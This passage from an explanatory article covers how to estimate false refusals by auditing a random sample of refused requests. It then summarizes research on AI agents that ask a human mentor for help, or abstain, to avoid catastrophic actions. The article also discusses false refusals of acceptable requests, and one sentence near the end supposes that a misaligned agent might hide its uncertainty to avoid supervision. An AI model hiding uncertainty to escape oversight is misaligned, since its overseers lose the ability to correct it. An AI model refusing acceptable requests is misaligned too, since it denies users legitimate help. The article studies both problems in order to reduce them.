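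The mistake counts also weight a missed harm and a false refusal equally. A learner that follows the √T strategy above deliberately answers up to 1,000 harmful kinds of request to find the one acceptable kind, which is reasonable for spam but not for weapons. The √T and T rates are poor forecasts of how many mistakes a particular product will make, because few production filters update after every case and ordinary users don't choose the worst possible sequence of requests. The rates do show that more traffic alone won't correct false refusals if nobody reviews the refused requests.

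### Auditing a random sample of refusals

A human reviewer can label a refused request without the system ever answering it. This removes the one-sidedness without exposing anyone to harm.

Suppose a system refused 20,000 requests last month. Reviewers check 400 chosen at random and find that 60 were acceptable, a share of 15%. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85/400) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. The system therefore made roughly 3,000 false refusals, and probably between 2,300 and 3,700.

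The 15% is the share of refusals that were wrong, not the false-positive rate. If the system received a million acceptable requests that month, 3,000 false refusals would be a false-positive rate of 0.3%. The sample must also be random, which appeals are not. They come from users who know about the refusal and care enough to object, so the share of successful appeals could be much higher or lower than 15%.

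Reviewers' own errors also affect the estimate. If they wrongly overturn 5% of the correct refusals and wrongly uphold 10% of the false ones, the same 60 findings would mean that about 11.8% of refusals were false, and the estimate would fall from 3,000 to about 2,350. A second reviewer can check part of the sample to show how large this problem might be.

An audit of this size can miss small groups. If one unusual kind of acceptable request accounts for 100 of the 20,000 refusals, there is a 13% chance that the sample of 400 will include none of them. A team that suspects a problem in one language or subject should draw a separate sample from that group, then weight the results when it calculates the overall rate.

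### Asking for help before a catastrophe

Audits find mistakes after they happen, which is too late if one mistake could do irreparable damage. Benjamin Plaut, an AI safety researcher at UC Berkeley, has studied when an agent can learn safely by asking a human mentor first.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent tries to keep the product of these probabilities high. An agent that is 99.99% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 10,000 steps. The agent learns nothing from its own actions, only from asking a mentor what to do.

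In general, an agent cannot reliably avoid catastrophe if it asks a mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps. Plaut and colleagues show this by dividing the possible situations into many small regions whose correct actions are unrelated. The agent has to guess in most regions, and its chance of causing a catastrophe approaches certainty as the number of steps grows, even though the mentor never causes one.

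The positive result makes two main assumptions. The first, local generalization, is that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Copying the action to a situation at distance s lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L·s, for some constant L. The second is that the mentor's behavior follows some rule in a class that an ordinary online learner could learn. It is enough for the class to have finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension if situations don't concentrate too heavily in a few places.

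The agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm, except that it asks for help in two cases. It asks on a random share of steps, which keeps it learning. It also asks before taking an action if it has no record of the mentor taking that action in a similar situation.

This second trigger differs from the referral rule, which selects cases near the threshold. The toy learner accepted the request written in code words, at (−3, 0.5), by a wide margin. But the closest request it had correctly answered, the curious question at (2, −1.6), is 5.4 away. An agent that asks about unfamiliar cases would have referred the coded request unless its distance limit was very high.

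After T steps, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is lower than the mentor's by at most the order of

T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T

and the number of questions is at most of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), apart from a logarithmic factor. Here n is how many numbers describe a situation. The gap shrinks to zero, and so does the share of steps on which the agent asks. But both shrink very slowly unless n is small. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a million steps with n = 1 give a gap of 1% and 100,000 questions. With n = 10, they give a gap of 52% and about 720,000 questions.

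*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to actions with lasting effects, where the agent must also earn a high reward. In the paper's "Heaven or Hell" example, one untried action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which without help. With a mentor and similar assumptions, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while the agent asks for help on a shrinking share of steps.

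If no mentor is available, the agent can still decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that receives zero reward when it abstains and doesn't find out what reward acting would have brought. This resembles apple tasting, except that a single bad action can cause an arbitrarily large loss. An agent that always acts on the first step can have an infinite expected loss, and if every situation is far from what the agent knows, it has no safe way to learn.

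The algorithm therefore explores only near familiar situations, and it stops acting in a region once the evidence shows that acting there does harm. If situations come independently from one fixed source and rewards change gradually between similar situations, its average loss compared with the best policy approaches zero. The agent has to start from a situation where acting is known to be beneficial.

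*AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut's overview of this research, says that the algorithm for asking a mentor is not meant for deployment, because it has to measure similarity between situations perfectly. An experiment with the video game CoinRun shows how hard that can be. Agents trained with a coin always at the right-hand end of the level ignored the coin when it was elsewhere and ran to the wall. Two simple rules for asking for help worked best: asking when the agent's most likely action had a low probability, and deciding at random at each step whether to ask. Several more elaborate methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than handing over levels at random.

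Plaut also tested language-model agents that could quit a risky task. Explicit instructions on when to quit raised their average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The experiment did not test a prompt that urged caution without mentioning quitting, so the gain may come partly from the general reminder to be careful.

Plaut acknowledges that a misaligned agent might hide its uncertainty to avoid supervision, so he proposes asking for help as part of training, not as a way to catch such an agent later. Because people may also respond too slowly to approve every action, he wants an agent that has asked for help to do nothing, or follow a safe fallback, until a person replies.
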